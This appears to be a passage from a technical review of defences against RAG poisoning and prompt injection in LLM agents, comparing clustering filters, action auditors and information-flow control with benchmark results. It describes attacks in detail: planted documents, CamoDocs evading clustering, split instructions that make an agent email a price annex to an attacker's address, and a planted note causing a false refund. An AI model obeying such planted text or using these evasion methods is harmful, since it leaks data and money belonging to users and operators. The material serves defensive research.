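| Attack success rate | Llama-2-13B, three planted | Llama-2-13B, five planted | GPT-4o, three planted | GPT-4o, five planted |
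|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| RobustRAG | 28% | 70% | 27% | 33% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 5% | 6% | 3% |

With Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG worked fairly well until the attacker controlled half the documents. With GPT-4o, it didn't help even when only three were false. GPT-4o was already much better at resisting the planted documents, so RobustRAG's vote may have had little room to improve the results.

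### Filters that remove too much, or look at one text

TrustRAG, an earlier clustering defence, groups the retrieved texts by embedding similarity and shared wording, removes unusually tight groups, and then removes documents that conflict with what the model learned in training. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that TrustRAG caught 92% to 98% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG, depending on the collection, but also removed 55% to 69% of the harmless texts.

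Accuracy can fall sharply when the model has no relevant knowledge of its own. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran TrustRAG without any attack on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. With no documents, the model scored 3.3%. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed 12.8% of the documents and accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. Accuracy on NeoQA never exceeded 12.6% at any TrustRAG threshold the researchers tried.

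Clustering also gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one document. When Yu and colleagues planted a single text per question, TrustRAG reduced attack success only from 27.5% to 26.0%.

Cheng and colleagues' defence, RAGuard, retrieves three times as many texts as the model will read, but tests each text alone. It splits the text in two and uses a small language model to measure how unpredictable each half is. It flags the text if the two scores differ too much, if either score is too high, or if the whole text is too similar to the question. Against PoisonedRAG, it missed 4% to 8% of planted texts and flagged 3% to 10% of harmless ones, a much better balance between the two error rates than TrustRAG's.

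These results show that PoisonedRAG leaves traces in individual documents, either awkward wording or an unusually close match to the question. They don't show that RAGuard can detect coordination. An attacker who writes fluent texts and avoids copying the question would weaken all three tests, no matter how many documents agree. As published, the similarity rule flags a text that matches the question better than 97.5% of texts drawn at random from the database. Almost everything a retriever returns from millions of texts should meet that condition, so the low false-positive rates suggest that the rule worked differently in the experiments.

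### Planted documents that do not cluster

An attacker who knows about clustering can try to make the documents less alike. Jiao and colleagues tested two such attacks on GuardRAG. In the first, the attacker wrote three documents in one style of argument and two in another, and attack success with GuardRAG was still only 6%. However, the five documents must usually have stayed in one cluster, because the filter removed 99% of the planted documents. It removes only one cluster per question, so if the two sets had been in separate clusters, it would have removed only the larger set, or about 60%. The test therefore shows little about what would happen if the documents had split.

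In the second, stronger attack, the attacker wrote 15 candidate documents and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were less concentrated but that the system would still retrieve. GuardRAG removed 72% of the planted documents, and attack success was 23%, compared with 77% without a defence. Accuracy with the filter was 64%.

Jung and colleagues designed an attack, CamoDocs, to avoid clustering. It mixes false statements with harmless text, changes some of the harmless wording so that the documents' embeddings spread out, and does not copy the question. They planted ten documents per question and tested seven defences. The table shows results for three of the defences on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

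| Attack success rate | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes documents repeating the question | 8% | 75% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 8% | 29% |

The attack on TrustRAG succeeded 11.5% of the time without the step that spreads out the embeddings and 28.7% of the time with it. With random word changes, it succeeded 16.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the loss of the cluster defeats TrustRAG more than the odd wording does. RobustRAG does equally badly against both attacks because it doesn't use clusters, and ten planted documents can easily form a majority.

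CamoDocs also worked against newer models. Averaged over the seven defences, it succeeded on 61.8% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With TrustRAG, the success rate for Claude was only 8.3%, perhaps because TrustRAG's second stage relies on the model's internal knowledge. GuardRAG wasn't one of the seven defences, but its own adaptive test suggests that it would lose some effectiveness against CamoDocs.

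A document that avoids detection by not copying the question is harder to get retrieved, and CamoDocs averaged only 32% on Natural Questions and 25% on MS MARCO with Llama-3.1-8B. The altered text can also read as broken English, so a fluency check might catch documents that clustering misses.

The simplest way to avoid forming a cluster is to plant only one document. Jung and colleagues found that CorruptRAG succeeded against TrustRAG 30.0% of the time with one document per question and 8.3% of the time with ten. Repeating a false claim makes it more persuasive, but it can also make the attack easier to find.

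### Telling collusion from agreement

Cordon-MAS, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, treats agreement between sources as a reason for trust, whereas GuardRAG treats close resemblance as a reason for suspicion. Its Extractor, a language model, reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short factual claims. An Auditor compares the claims, a Gate decides whether enough of them have passed, and a Synthesizer writes the answer using only those claims. The Synthesizer never receives the documents, so it isn't exposed to their persuasive wording.

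The Auditor gives each claim a risk score,

R = I × (1 − S).

I is how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. A claim fails if R exceeds 0.65 and passes if R is 0.45 or less. The Auditor sets aside anything in between as uncertain.

Suppose a false claim has an influence of 0.9 and no other document supports it, so its risk is 0.9 and it fails. If the attacker adds a second document repeating the claim and one honest document disagrees, half of the other claims support it. The risk drops to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, just low enough to pass.

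Cordon-MAS lowered the average success rate of attacks using a single planted document from 27.5% to 2.1% across five collections. The 2.1% figure may be too optimistic, because attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on a second sample of 100 questions from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, compared with 2.0% on the original sample. Because of its caution, the system also answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. These answers were correct more often than those of an ordinary RAG system, but the system answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the ordinary one.

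When several planted documents supported each other, they got past the Auditor 70.3% of the time. The published figures for how often they also changed the answer are inconsistent. Yu and colleagues give success rates of 8% and 10% in a comparison with another defence, but they estimated these by scaling the audit results. Elsewhere they report 46.9% on SciFact, falling to 26.5% when the Auditor could also use the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim was plausible.

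They argue that the weakness is fundamental. If an attacker controls all the retrieved sources, nothing in those sources can distinguish collusion from real agreement.

A check that uses only the documents' text can't always tell which ones an attacker wrote, even when some sources are honest. Suppose five documents say that a company moved its office to Lyon, and five equally convincing ones say it moved to Lille. The attacker could have written either group, and the ten texts would be the same. The check must give the same result in both cases, so it can't correctly identify the attacker's documents in both. It can report that the sources conflict, but it would find no conflict if the attacker had also replaced the honest documents with matching ones.

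This limit applies to defences against a perfect imitation, and current attacks are often far from perfect. GuardRAG works as well as it does because most planted documents resemble each other too closely. But the CamoDocs results suggest that attackers can remove at least some of this similarity, so a defence that relies on it may stop working.

To go further, the system needs information that the attacker didn't write. Yu and colleagues suggest records of who published a document, a trusted reference source, or cryptographic signatures. The model's own knowledge can also help, but only for facts it has learned, so it probably wouldn't help with a recent office move. When they tested the plausibility check against five documents that all presented a false claim as a recent correction, the attack still succeeded on 26% of SciFact questions, though on none from Natural Questions.

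### Could clustering find complementary fragments?

The tests of GuardRAG, TrustRAG and CamoDocs all used planted documents that support the same answer. They did not measure how clustering handles fragments with different content, but there are reasons to expect it to do badly.

In the supplier example, the wiki page and the calendar note overlap in subject, but the wiki page is probably more similar to other pages about reports, and the note to other calendar entries. Grouping by meaning would tend to place each fragment with harmless documents. Even if GuardRAG grouped the pair together, it would ignore them because it considers only clusters of three or more. For the same reason, it would miss the two documents that together imply Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, although their subjects are closer.

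Adjusting the settings wouldn't help much. If GuardRAG treated two documents as a cluster, it would start removing ordinary pairs of related documents. A looser threshold might group the wiki page with the calendar note, but it would also include benign documents, as happened with Macungie.

Clustering could still stop some of these attacks by accident. An attacker might plant several reworded copies of each fragment to make retrieval more likely. The copies of the wiki page would form one cluster and the copies of the calendar note another. GuardRAG would remove only the higher-scoring cluster, but losing one fragment is usually enough to stop the attack. Exact copies would be safer for the attacker, because the step that removes near-duplicates would leave one copy of each fragment, too few to form a cluster.

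Isolating documents, as RobustRAG does, should work better against complementary fragments than against coordinated poisoning. If a model reads the wiki page and the calendar note in separate runs, neither run includes the whole plan. A run with only the calendar note might still propose sending the summary to the archive address, but the other runs would probably outvote it.

Isolation also prevents a system from combining information from harmless documents. Without an attack, Cordon-MAS answered 79% of questions from MS MARCO but only 40% from HotpotQA, and Yu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to an Extractor that processes each document independently. An office agent that has to find a rule in one place and an address in another would face the same problem in much of its ordinary work.

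Grouping items by the account that created them or the time they appeared might work better than grouping them by content, since two fragments about different subjects could still share an author. But the system can use a shared author only if it records where each item came from, and the attacker can avoid sharing one by using separate accounts.

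## Checking the agent's next action against what it has read

The checks described so far examine the texts an agent reads. A defender can also examine the action the agent proposes after it has combined the fragments. In the supplier example, the planted texts only describe office procedure, but the pending tool call contains a recipient and two attachments. An auditor can compare this email with what the employee asked for, without working out how the wiki page and the calendar note might fit together.

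The auditor's task also narrows to picking out the few actions that serve the attacker. An agent under attack usually does a lot of legitimate work in the same run, and most of that work depends on outside text too.

### The moment of decision

Liu and colleagues apply the check to "boundary actions", which are fully specified messages or tool calls that would have an outside, lasting or delivered effect. Examples include sending an email, changing a file that remains after the run, and handing over a finished report. Searching a mailbox doesn't count, and neither does delegating work to a sub-agent, but an email that the sub-agent is about to send does.

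For each boundary action, the auditor receives

U = (I, P, b).

I is the initial context: the user's request, the standing instructions, the available tools, and any skills and memory the agent started with. P is the record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs so far, and b is the pending action with all its arguments. The auditor returns PASS or BLOCK before b takes effect. It doesn't receive the action's result, later events, or the agent's private reasoning, which systems record inconsistently.

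The auditor should block an action if its effect depends on the planted text and it achieves or materially advances the attacker's aim. The presence of planted text in the record isn't enough reason to block an action. For example, the auditor should allow a message that warns the user about an injection. In the supplier example, it should let the agent save a draft of the summary but block the email to the archive address.

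### Tracing each part of a refund

Liu and colleagues' auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), runs on an ordinary language model without special training. The refund case described earlier shows how it works. The agent has issued two legitimate refunds and is about to issue a third because a planted note claims that an older refund never arrived.

PAA starts by listing every text in the record as a possible source. Ordinary code marks the user's request and the system prompt as out of the attacker's reach and everything else as reachable. A model then extracts what the user requested and which files the user told the agent to rely on, with a quotation for each entry. Code accepts an entry only if its quotation appears in the request. In this case, the files include the company's payment record.

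Next, the model splits the pending action into the elements that determine its effect, such as the operation, the recipient, the amount and any claim the action rests on. For each of the refund's six elements, the model looks for the text that supplied its value and the text that led the agent to choose it. An agent that copies an amount from a tool output is using data normally, but one that issues a refund because the same output describes the customer as unpaid is letting the output steer it. The harmful element here is the claim that the older refund never arrived. PAA traces both the claim and the agent's decision to rely on it to the planted note, and finds an earlier message in which the agent adopted the note's statement.

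Code then checks each quotation against the source it cites. A quotation passes if it appears there in full. One of at least eight words also passes if 60% of its six-word sequences appear there. An element whose quotation fails can't justify a block. This guards against invented evidence, but not against misreadings of genuine passages.

For every element traced to a reachable source, the model finally judges four things: whether the request warrants this use of the source, whether the source served as data or as steering, whether another visible text contradicts it, and how far the action departs from what the request supports. Code blocks the action if at least one element meets the following condition:

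reachable source ∧ verified quotation ∧ no warrant ∧ material effect ∧ (unqualified steering ∨ verified conflict).

Steering is unqualified if the source, such as an ordinary document, has no authority to set rules or grant permission. A file that the user told the agent to follow has some authority. All the conditions must hold for the same source and the same element of the action, so doubts about a payment's amount can't justify blocking it over its recipient.

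The claim about the older refund meets the condition in both ways, because the note was not an authorized source of refund instructions and the payment record listed the order as already refunded. PAA therefore blocks the third refund and allows the first two, which agree with the records.

In the supplier example, PAA would trace the recipient to the calendar note. It should block the email if the model treats the note as a rule, since the employee never told the agent to follow it. If the model treats the address as a fact, PAA could block the email only if something else the agent has read contradicted the note, and nothing does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that steering disguised as data gets through when no visible evidence contradicts it.

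The rule may also fail when elements are harmful only in combination. Suppose the archive belonged to an approved partner who may receive summaries but not prices. The recipient and the attachment might each look acceptable, and the rule doesn't separately test the two together.

### Results on 3,112 actions

To build a benchmark, Liu and colleagues recorded two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, doing harmless tasks in eight settings, such as order handling, email and code review. They designed attacks around these recordings, reran the tasks with the planted text in place, and kept the attacks that worked while the agent still completed its task. The benchmark has 479 pairs of attacked and harmless runs, containing 3,112 boundary actions, of which an auditor should block 1,140. Because it includes only successful attacks, it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

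They compared PAA with three earlier auditors. VIGIL checks a proposed action against the user's stated intent. ARGUS builds a graph of what influenced what, and allows an action only if trusted sources support it and the action stays within limits derived from the request, such as permitted recipients. AgentDoG is a small model trained to detect risky actions in an agent's record. In the table, recall is the share of actions advancing an attack that the auditor blocked, and the false-block rate is the share of other actions that it blocked.

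| Auditor and its model | Recall, Claude Code | False blocks, Claude Code | Recall, Codex | False blocks, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 6% | 86% | 8% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 89% | 22% | 68% | 14% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 33% | 47% | 16% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 53% | 43% | 55% | 31% |
| VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 14% | 31% | 23% |
| VIGIL, GPT-5.5 | 20% | 14% | 15% | 12% |
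| AgentDoG, its own model | 40% | 41% | 32% | 27% |

The table is somewhat unfair to ARGUS and VIGIL because they judge only tool calls, and the benchmark counts every final message as passed by them. This lowers both their recall and their false-block rates. On tool calls alone, with Claude Sonnet 5, ARGUS had a recall of 75% on Claude Code and 78% on Codex, compared with 87% and 88% for PAA. ARGUS also wrongly blocked 48% and 20% of legitimate calls, while PAA blocked only 7%. With GPT-5.5 on Codex, ARGUS had higher recall than PAA (90% against 77%) but also more false blocks (39% against 14.5%).

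PAA's results depend heavily on the model it uses. Switching to GPT-5.5 more than tripled its false-block rate on Claude Code and cut its recall on Codex by 18 percentage points. Some of the false blocks were arguably correct. In one Codex setting, the user prohibited creating files, but a skill the agent had loaded required it. PAA blocked many of the resulting actions, which the benchmark counts as legitimate because no attacker caused them. Excluding that setting's legitimate actions lowers the Codex false-block rate to 5.6% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 7.6% with GPT-5.5.

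Tracing influence would not be enough without the later judgements. A rule that blocked every action traced to a reachable source would stop between 84% and nearly 100% of legitimate actions, because harmless runs read the same kinds of text. Removing the requirement of a material effect raised the false-block rate by 9 to 11 percentage points, and removing the search for conflicts lowered recall by 8 to 27 points.

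These figures don't measure recall on fragmented injections. Each attack used only one injection surface, such as memory or tool outputs, though its text could appear in several places within that surface. The benchmark also excludes attacks that simply split one instruction into pieces. PAA traces each element to its own source, so it should work against an attack whose recipient and attachment come from different texts, but this hasn't been tested.

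PAA also uses a lot of compute, typically three or four model requests and 64,000 to 71,000 tokens for each action. A small specialised model needs much less. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one with four billion parameters in *StepGuard*, using pairs of runs that share a history and then diverge at one risky step. On two agent benchmarks, it reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% and utility by 2.8 percentage points. Those benchmarks don't test fragmented injections either.

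### What false blocks cost over a whole run

A false-block rate of 6% sounds low, but an agent may take several boundary actions in one task. For a harmless run with three, and assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.06)³ ≈ 17%.

Three is a realistic number, since the harmless runs in the benchmark averaged 2.6 boundary actions on Claude Code and 3.7 on Codex.

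The measured interruptions are roughly consistent with this estimate. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA blocked an outside or lasting action in 5% to 7% of the harmless runs that contained one. It withheld a finished result in 7.5% of harmless Claude Code runs and 13.8% of harmless Codex runs. Even if no run had both kinds of interruption, at most about 10% of the Claude Code runs and 21% of the Codex runs were affected. With GPT-5.5, PAA withheld the finished result in 38% and 21% of harmless runs, rates that few offices would accept.

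### Removing sources to find a cause

PAA relies on a model's reading of the record to decide what caused an action. A more direct method is to remove a source, run the agent again and see whether it still proposes the action. Let f(S) be 1 if the agent proposes the action after reading the set of sources S, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of removing source i from the full set N is then

f(N) − f(N without i).

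The answer depends on whether the sources are complementary or redundant. In the supplier example they are complementary, because the agent would email the price annex to the archive address only after reading both fragments. If two pages contain the same complete instruction, they are redundant, because reading either one is enough to cause the action.

| | Complementary fragments | Redundant copies |
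|---|---|---|
| Agent reads neither A nor B | No action | No action |
| Agent reads only A | No action | Action |
| Agent reads only B | No action | Action |
| Agent reads both | Action | Action |
| Effect of removing one from the pair | The action stops | Nothing changes |
| Effect of adding one alone | Nothing changes | The action appears |

A removal test therefore identifies both fragments of a split instruction, much as replacing fragments stopped most attacks in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. But when two sources contain redundant copies, removing either one has no effect, so neither appears to matter. Adding one source at a time identifies both copies but misses both fragments. Averaging the two effects gives every source in the table a score of ½, so every cause is detected, but the average doesn't show whether the sources are complementary or redundant.

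An attacker can defeat a test that removes one item at a time by planting two reworded copies of each fragment. Removing any one copy then changes nothing, because the other is still there. Removing each pair of items in turn would reveal the cause, but with 20 items that takes 190 reruns instead of 20, and three copies of each fragment would require removing triples. Testing every combination of 20 items would take more than a million runs. The agent's behaviour also varies between runs, so a defender might have to repeat each test.

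### Rerunning the agent with less influence

Three defences avoid this problem by treating all the outside text, or at least all the suspicious parts of it, as one source.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still proposes the same tool call, the outside text must be sufficient to cause it, so MELON flags the call as an attack. This test resembles adding a source alone and has the same weakness. In the supplier attack, the planted texts work only in combination with the employee's request for a summary. Without that request, the agent would probably have no reason to send anything, and MELON would attribute the email to the user's request.

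*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks a tool call by rerunning the agent's decision with the same request and action history but weakened outside text. A language model rewrites tool outputs so that structured data becomes plain sentences and commands become third-person statements. The strictest setting also weakens justifications, so a payment "required to complete this task" becomes one that is claimed to be relevant. If the rerun produces an identical call, AttriGuard allows the original. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call fits the request. If the tool doesn't reappear, AttriGuard blocks the call. Redundant copies of an injection don't help the attacker here, because the rewriting weakens all of them at once.

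AgentSentry combines the two approaches. After each tool output, it compares up to four versions of the agent's situation without carrying out any of the resulting actions (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *AgentSentry*).

| | Outside text as received | Suspicious instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | What does the agent propose? | Does it still propose that? |
| A fixed probe that looks for attempts at control | What action does the outside text call for? | Does that action disappear? |

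AgentSentry raises an alarm if removing the suspicious instructions makes both the agent's proposal and the probe's action disappear. It also raises one if influence shifts from the user to the outside text over three successive tool outputs, or if the agent proposes an action that the probe exposed a few steps earlier. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. In one test on office tasks, the agent completed 92.3% of tasks under attack this way. Stopping at the alarm was just as secure, but the agent then completed only 55.4%.

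Zhang and colleagues tested all three defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The table shows the range of results across three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max), with each model's results averaged over three types of attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely under attack | Harmless tasks interrupted |
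|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| MELON | 1–2% | 28–41% | 14–24% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

AttriGuard did better in tests by its designers, He and colleagues, where none of four fixed attacks succeeded. Those tests excluded tasks that leave the decision to untrusted content and attacks that change only the agent's text, which may explain part of the difference. The designers also tested each defence against an automated attacker that revised its text over up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, attacks got past MELON in 82% of cases and past AttriGuard in 6.6%.

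AttriGuard and AgentSentry both depend on a difference between instructions and information, and the supplier example shows little of that difference. "Final summaries go to the archive address" is already a third-person statement, so AttriGuard's rewriting may leave it almost unchanged. AgentSentry's probe is designed to ignore ordinary procedures and factual claims. In a test of attacks designed against AgentSentry's mechanisms, the only two that succeeded planted a false recipient as plausible data. Three others of that kind failed because the text still sounded like a procedure to follow.

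### Influence and permission

An action can depend on outside text and still be what the user wants. In an example from *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. Removing the tool's output would stop the transfer, just as removing an injection would stop a theft, but in this case the user chose the recipient.

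To measure how much this matters, the researchers built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. They scored each action by removing each source in turn and comparing how much the request and the outside text supported the action. Taking the value from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, under both scoring models. On average, this shifted the score more than replacing the authorised recipient, Alice, with an unauthorised one did.

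AttriGuard had similar trouble on the matched cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its reviewing model blocked a larger share of the unauthorised actions it reviewed, but 57.5% of unauthorised actions passed without review, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. AttriGuard did much better in live runs of 14 tasks, where it reduced the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the user's request.

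An auditor therefore has to check whether an action was permitted separately from what influenced it. PAA does this by checking whether the user's request warrants each use of a source. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes SARA, which records the outside text that prompted an action but looks for permission only in the user's request and the results of earlier authorised steps. In each of the paper's four main tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time.

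### Late fragments and corrupted answers

An auditor can use only the evidence that has arrived when it makes its decision. The most direct test of this is small. Five of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed against AgentSentry misled the undefended agent with material spread over several tool outputs. AgentSentry blocked all five, though with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as 45%. It identified the right moment in only two cases and was off by one tool output in the other three, because the attack became recognisable only once enough fragments had arrived. The agent's actions had no real effects in this test, but a deployed agent couldn't take back an email it sent before the last fragment arrived.

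Longer tasks are harder to defend. The same researchers ran 96 attacks that used delayed triggers, poisoned memory or influence accumulated over several sources, each involving 3 to 24 texts. Eleven succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard. MELON kept the number to 32 only by withholding the email the user had requested, so it completed none of the tasks. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless runs.

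In half of these attacks, the agent sent an authorised message to an authorised recipient, but the message contained information from records that the agent should never have opened. AgentSentry missed 7 of these 48 attacks, and 43 of them when the researchers switched off its comparison across successive tool outputs. Checking the recipient would not have exposed these attacks, so an auditor has to check where the message's contents came from and whether the task required the agent to read them.

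Sometimes the harm is in the agent's answer rather than its tool calls. In one AgentDojo case, an agent compared hotels in Paris and London correctly, using only legitimate tool calls, then added an enthusiastic recommendation that an attacker had planted in the hotel reviews. AttriGuard doesn't try to stop such attacks because, like ARGUS and VIGIL, it checks only tool calls. AgentSentry prevented this attack by cleaning the reviews before the agent wrote its answer.

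Final messages make up 40% of the actions that an auditor should block in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, partly because the attacks leave the main task intact and end in a normal-looking report. PAA's recall on these messages works out to about 84% with Claude Sonnet 5, nearly as high as on tool calls. Its recall was weakest in code review, ranging from 33% to 78% across the two agents and two auditor models. About a third of the misses there came from incomplete tracing, typically because the agent had already written a corrupted report and PAA did not connect the short final message presenting it to the text that had corrupted it. A system could reduce this risk by checking the report when the agent saves it and storing the verdict.

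### Gaps in the record and attacks on the auditor

Tracing also fails if the record is incomplete. PAA's record includes a file's contents only if a tool output displayed them, so it would miss a fragment that reached the agent another way. If one fragment entered memory months earlier, the auditor may find the saved sentence but no sign of who wrote it.

Even a complete record may be too long for the auditor. AgentDoG had to cut the middle out of 17% of the Claude Code records and 42% of the Codex ones, and it performed close to chance. The cuts probably contributed, but may not be the only reason. For a fragmented injection, cutting the middle of the record could remove one of the two texts that explain the action.

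The operator must also decide what happens when the auditor fails to return a valid result. In the benchmark, an action was allowed if the auditor kept producing invalid output. This happened with PAA on only 5 to 25 actions per configuration, but an attacker who could trigger such failures could get malicious actions past the audit. Blocking those actions instead would let the same attacker halt the agent's work.

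Finally, the auditor reads text that the attacker wrote. Verifying quotations prevents PAA from blocking an action because of invented evidence, but a model still decides what a passage means and whether the request justifies using it. Planted text could lead the model to pass a harmful action, or make a harmless one look suspicious, for example by contradicting a genuine record. Liu and colleagues did not test either kind of attack.

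AttriGuard limits this exposure by giving its reviewing model only the user's request, the proposed call and the calls from the rerun. Planted text can therefore reach that model only through a call's arguments. PAA has a different kind of safeguard: it uses code to mark each source as reachable or not according to the channel it came through, so the source's wording cannot change the mark.

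## Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control bases its defence on source labels like those in Path-Aligned Attribution. The system labels every piece of data with its provenance, works out the label of anything made from that data, and has ordinary code check the labels before each tool call. The system therefore doesn't need to recognise malicious text.

### How labels combine

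The simplest labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The operator decides which sources get which. The user's request and the standing instructions are normally trusted, while web pages and outside emails are not. A value made from several inputs takes the least trusted of their labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this as a join, ⊔:

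label(output) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ),

where the result is T only if every input is T.

Costa and colleagues make the coarse assumption that everything in the context may have influenced the model's output, because nobody can trace exactly how data moves through a language model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) points out that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established tools for following untrusted data through a program, lose track of it at a model call.

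Labels can also record who may read a piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the price annex, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the supplier notes, then only Ben and Chloe may read a text made from both.

Costa and colleagues give two example policies. One allows a consequential tool call, such as sending an email, only if all the information that led to it is trusted. The other allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read that data. The second policy limits what an injection can leak but doesn't prevent the injection, since an attacker could still make the agent send an unwanted email to a colleague who may read the data.

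### The supplier request, with labels

Suppose people outside the company can edit the wiki and the calendar, so the operator labels both as untrusted. The table shows how the policy on consequential calls applies.

| What the agent has read | Label of its context | May it send an email? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | T | Yes |
| The request and the wiki page | U | No |
| The request and the calendar note | U | No |
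| The request and both texts | U | No |

Splitting the instruction doesn't help the attacker here, because each fragment has its own untrusted label and one such label is enough to block the email. The policy works without connecting the annex with the archive address.

Dividing an injection across items may hurt the attacker if the labelling is imperfect. Suppose the system wrongly labels 5% of planted items as trusted, and its errors are independent. An injection contained in one item avoids the untrusted label 5% of the time, but one that needs two items does so only 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. The defender loses this advantage if the errors coincide, for instance because the operator trusts the whole shared drive that holds both items. The defender also loses it if the policy checks only the recipient, since only the item with the address then has to be mislabelled.

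The drawback is that the table would look the same if both texts were genuine. After reading one wiki page, the agent couldn't even email a manager the employee had named.

Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that an injection reveals nothing to the attacker beyond what the task itself would have revealed, provided that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the system permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The computer-checked proof covers agents that fix their plan before reading. It assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. The proof doesn't cover unwanted actions other than leaks.

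The agent must lose access to the tools no later than its first untrusted read, since any delay gives an injected call time to run. If an injection were split into fragments, the agent would lose access when the first fragment arrived. But it could then no longer read an email and reply to it. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call also meets this security standard, so task completion must be measured separately.

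### FIDES

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces this drawback by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses tool calls. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the label of the planner's context. If adding the result would make the context less trusted or more confidential, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

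The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the program fills in the contents just before the call. Each argument keeps its own label, so a policy can require an email's recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in its body.

When the planner needs information from a text hidden in a variable, it can open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, so the policy may block later tool calls. Alternatively, it can question a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. The program stores the answer in a new variable and can restrict it to a fixed format, such as yes or no. Cordon-MAS similarly keeps retrieved documents away from the model that writes the final answer.

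For the supplier request, the planner can have the quarantined model summarise the retrieved texts and return the result to the employee. The fragments may distort the summary, but the planner never receives the rule about the archive, so the rule won't prompt it to send an email. The planner wouldn't receive a genuine archive rule either, so the agent would fail to follow it.

FIDES also labels answers by how much information they can carry. An operator may let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an important action, because an attacker who controls the answer can choose between only two outcomes. This exception could help an attacker who spreads an injection over many texts. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though ten such answers together can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. The operator would need to limit the number of answers as well as their format.

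In May 2025, Costa and colleagues reported that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Some attacks worked against every planner they tested, including FIDES, when the policy checks were off, so the security depends on the checks as well as on hiding data from the planner. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. FIDES's added mechanisms lowered utility by 6.3% when the checks were off. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026).

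The guarantee covers the data that a tool call carries, but not what an observer can infer from the call itself. If an agent emails a supplier only when its bid is the lowest, the supplier can learn something about the other bids just by receiving the email, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean blocking every call that others can observe once the agent has read anything confidential.

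### CaMeL

CaMeL, another design from 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside text. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs it. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's values as carrying capabilities that record where each value came from. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both implement the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and which keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context.

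| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| When it plans | Step by step during the task | Before reading outside text |
| What reads untrusted text | A quarantined model, or the planner if it opens a variable | A quarantined model |
| What carries a label | Messages, variables, tool arguments and results | The values in the program |
| What happens when a check fails | The call doesn't run | The system can ask the user to approve |

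A CaMeL program for the supplier request would find the notes, summarise them and show the employee the result. It would contain no email step, and the fragments couldn't add one. If the employee had asked the agent to email the summary to a manager, the program would take the manager's address from the request, and the fragments could affect only the summary's wording.

A fixed plan doesn't suit every task. Costa and colleagues call a request to complete today's to-do list data-dependent, because no single sequence of tool calls works for every possible list. A program written before the list is read would need to anticipate whatever might be on it. FIDES can instead open the variable containing the list and continue with fewer permissions.

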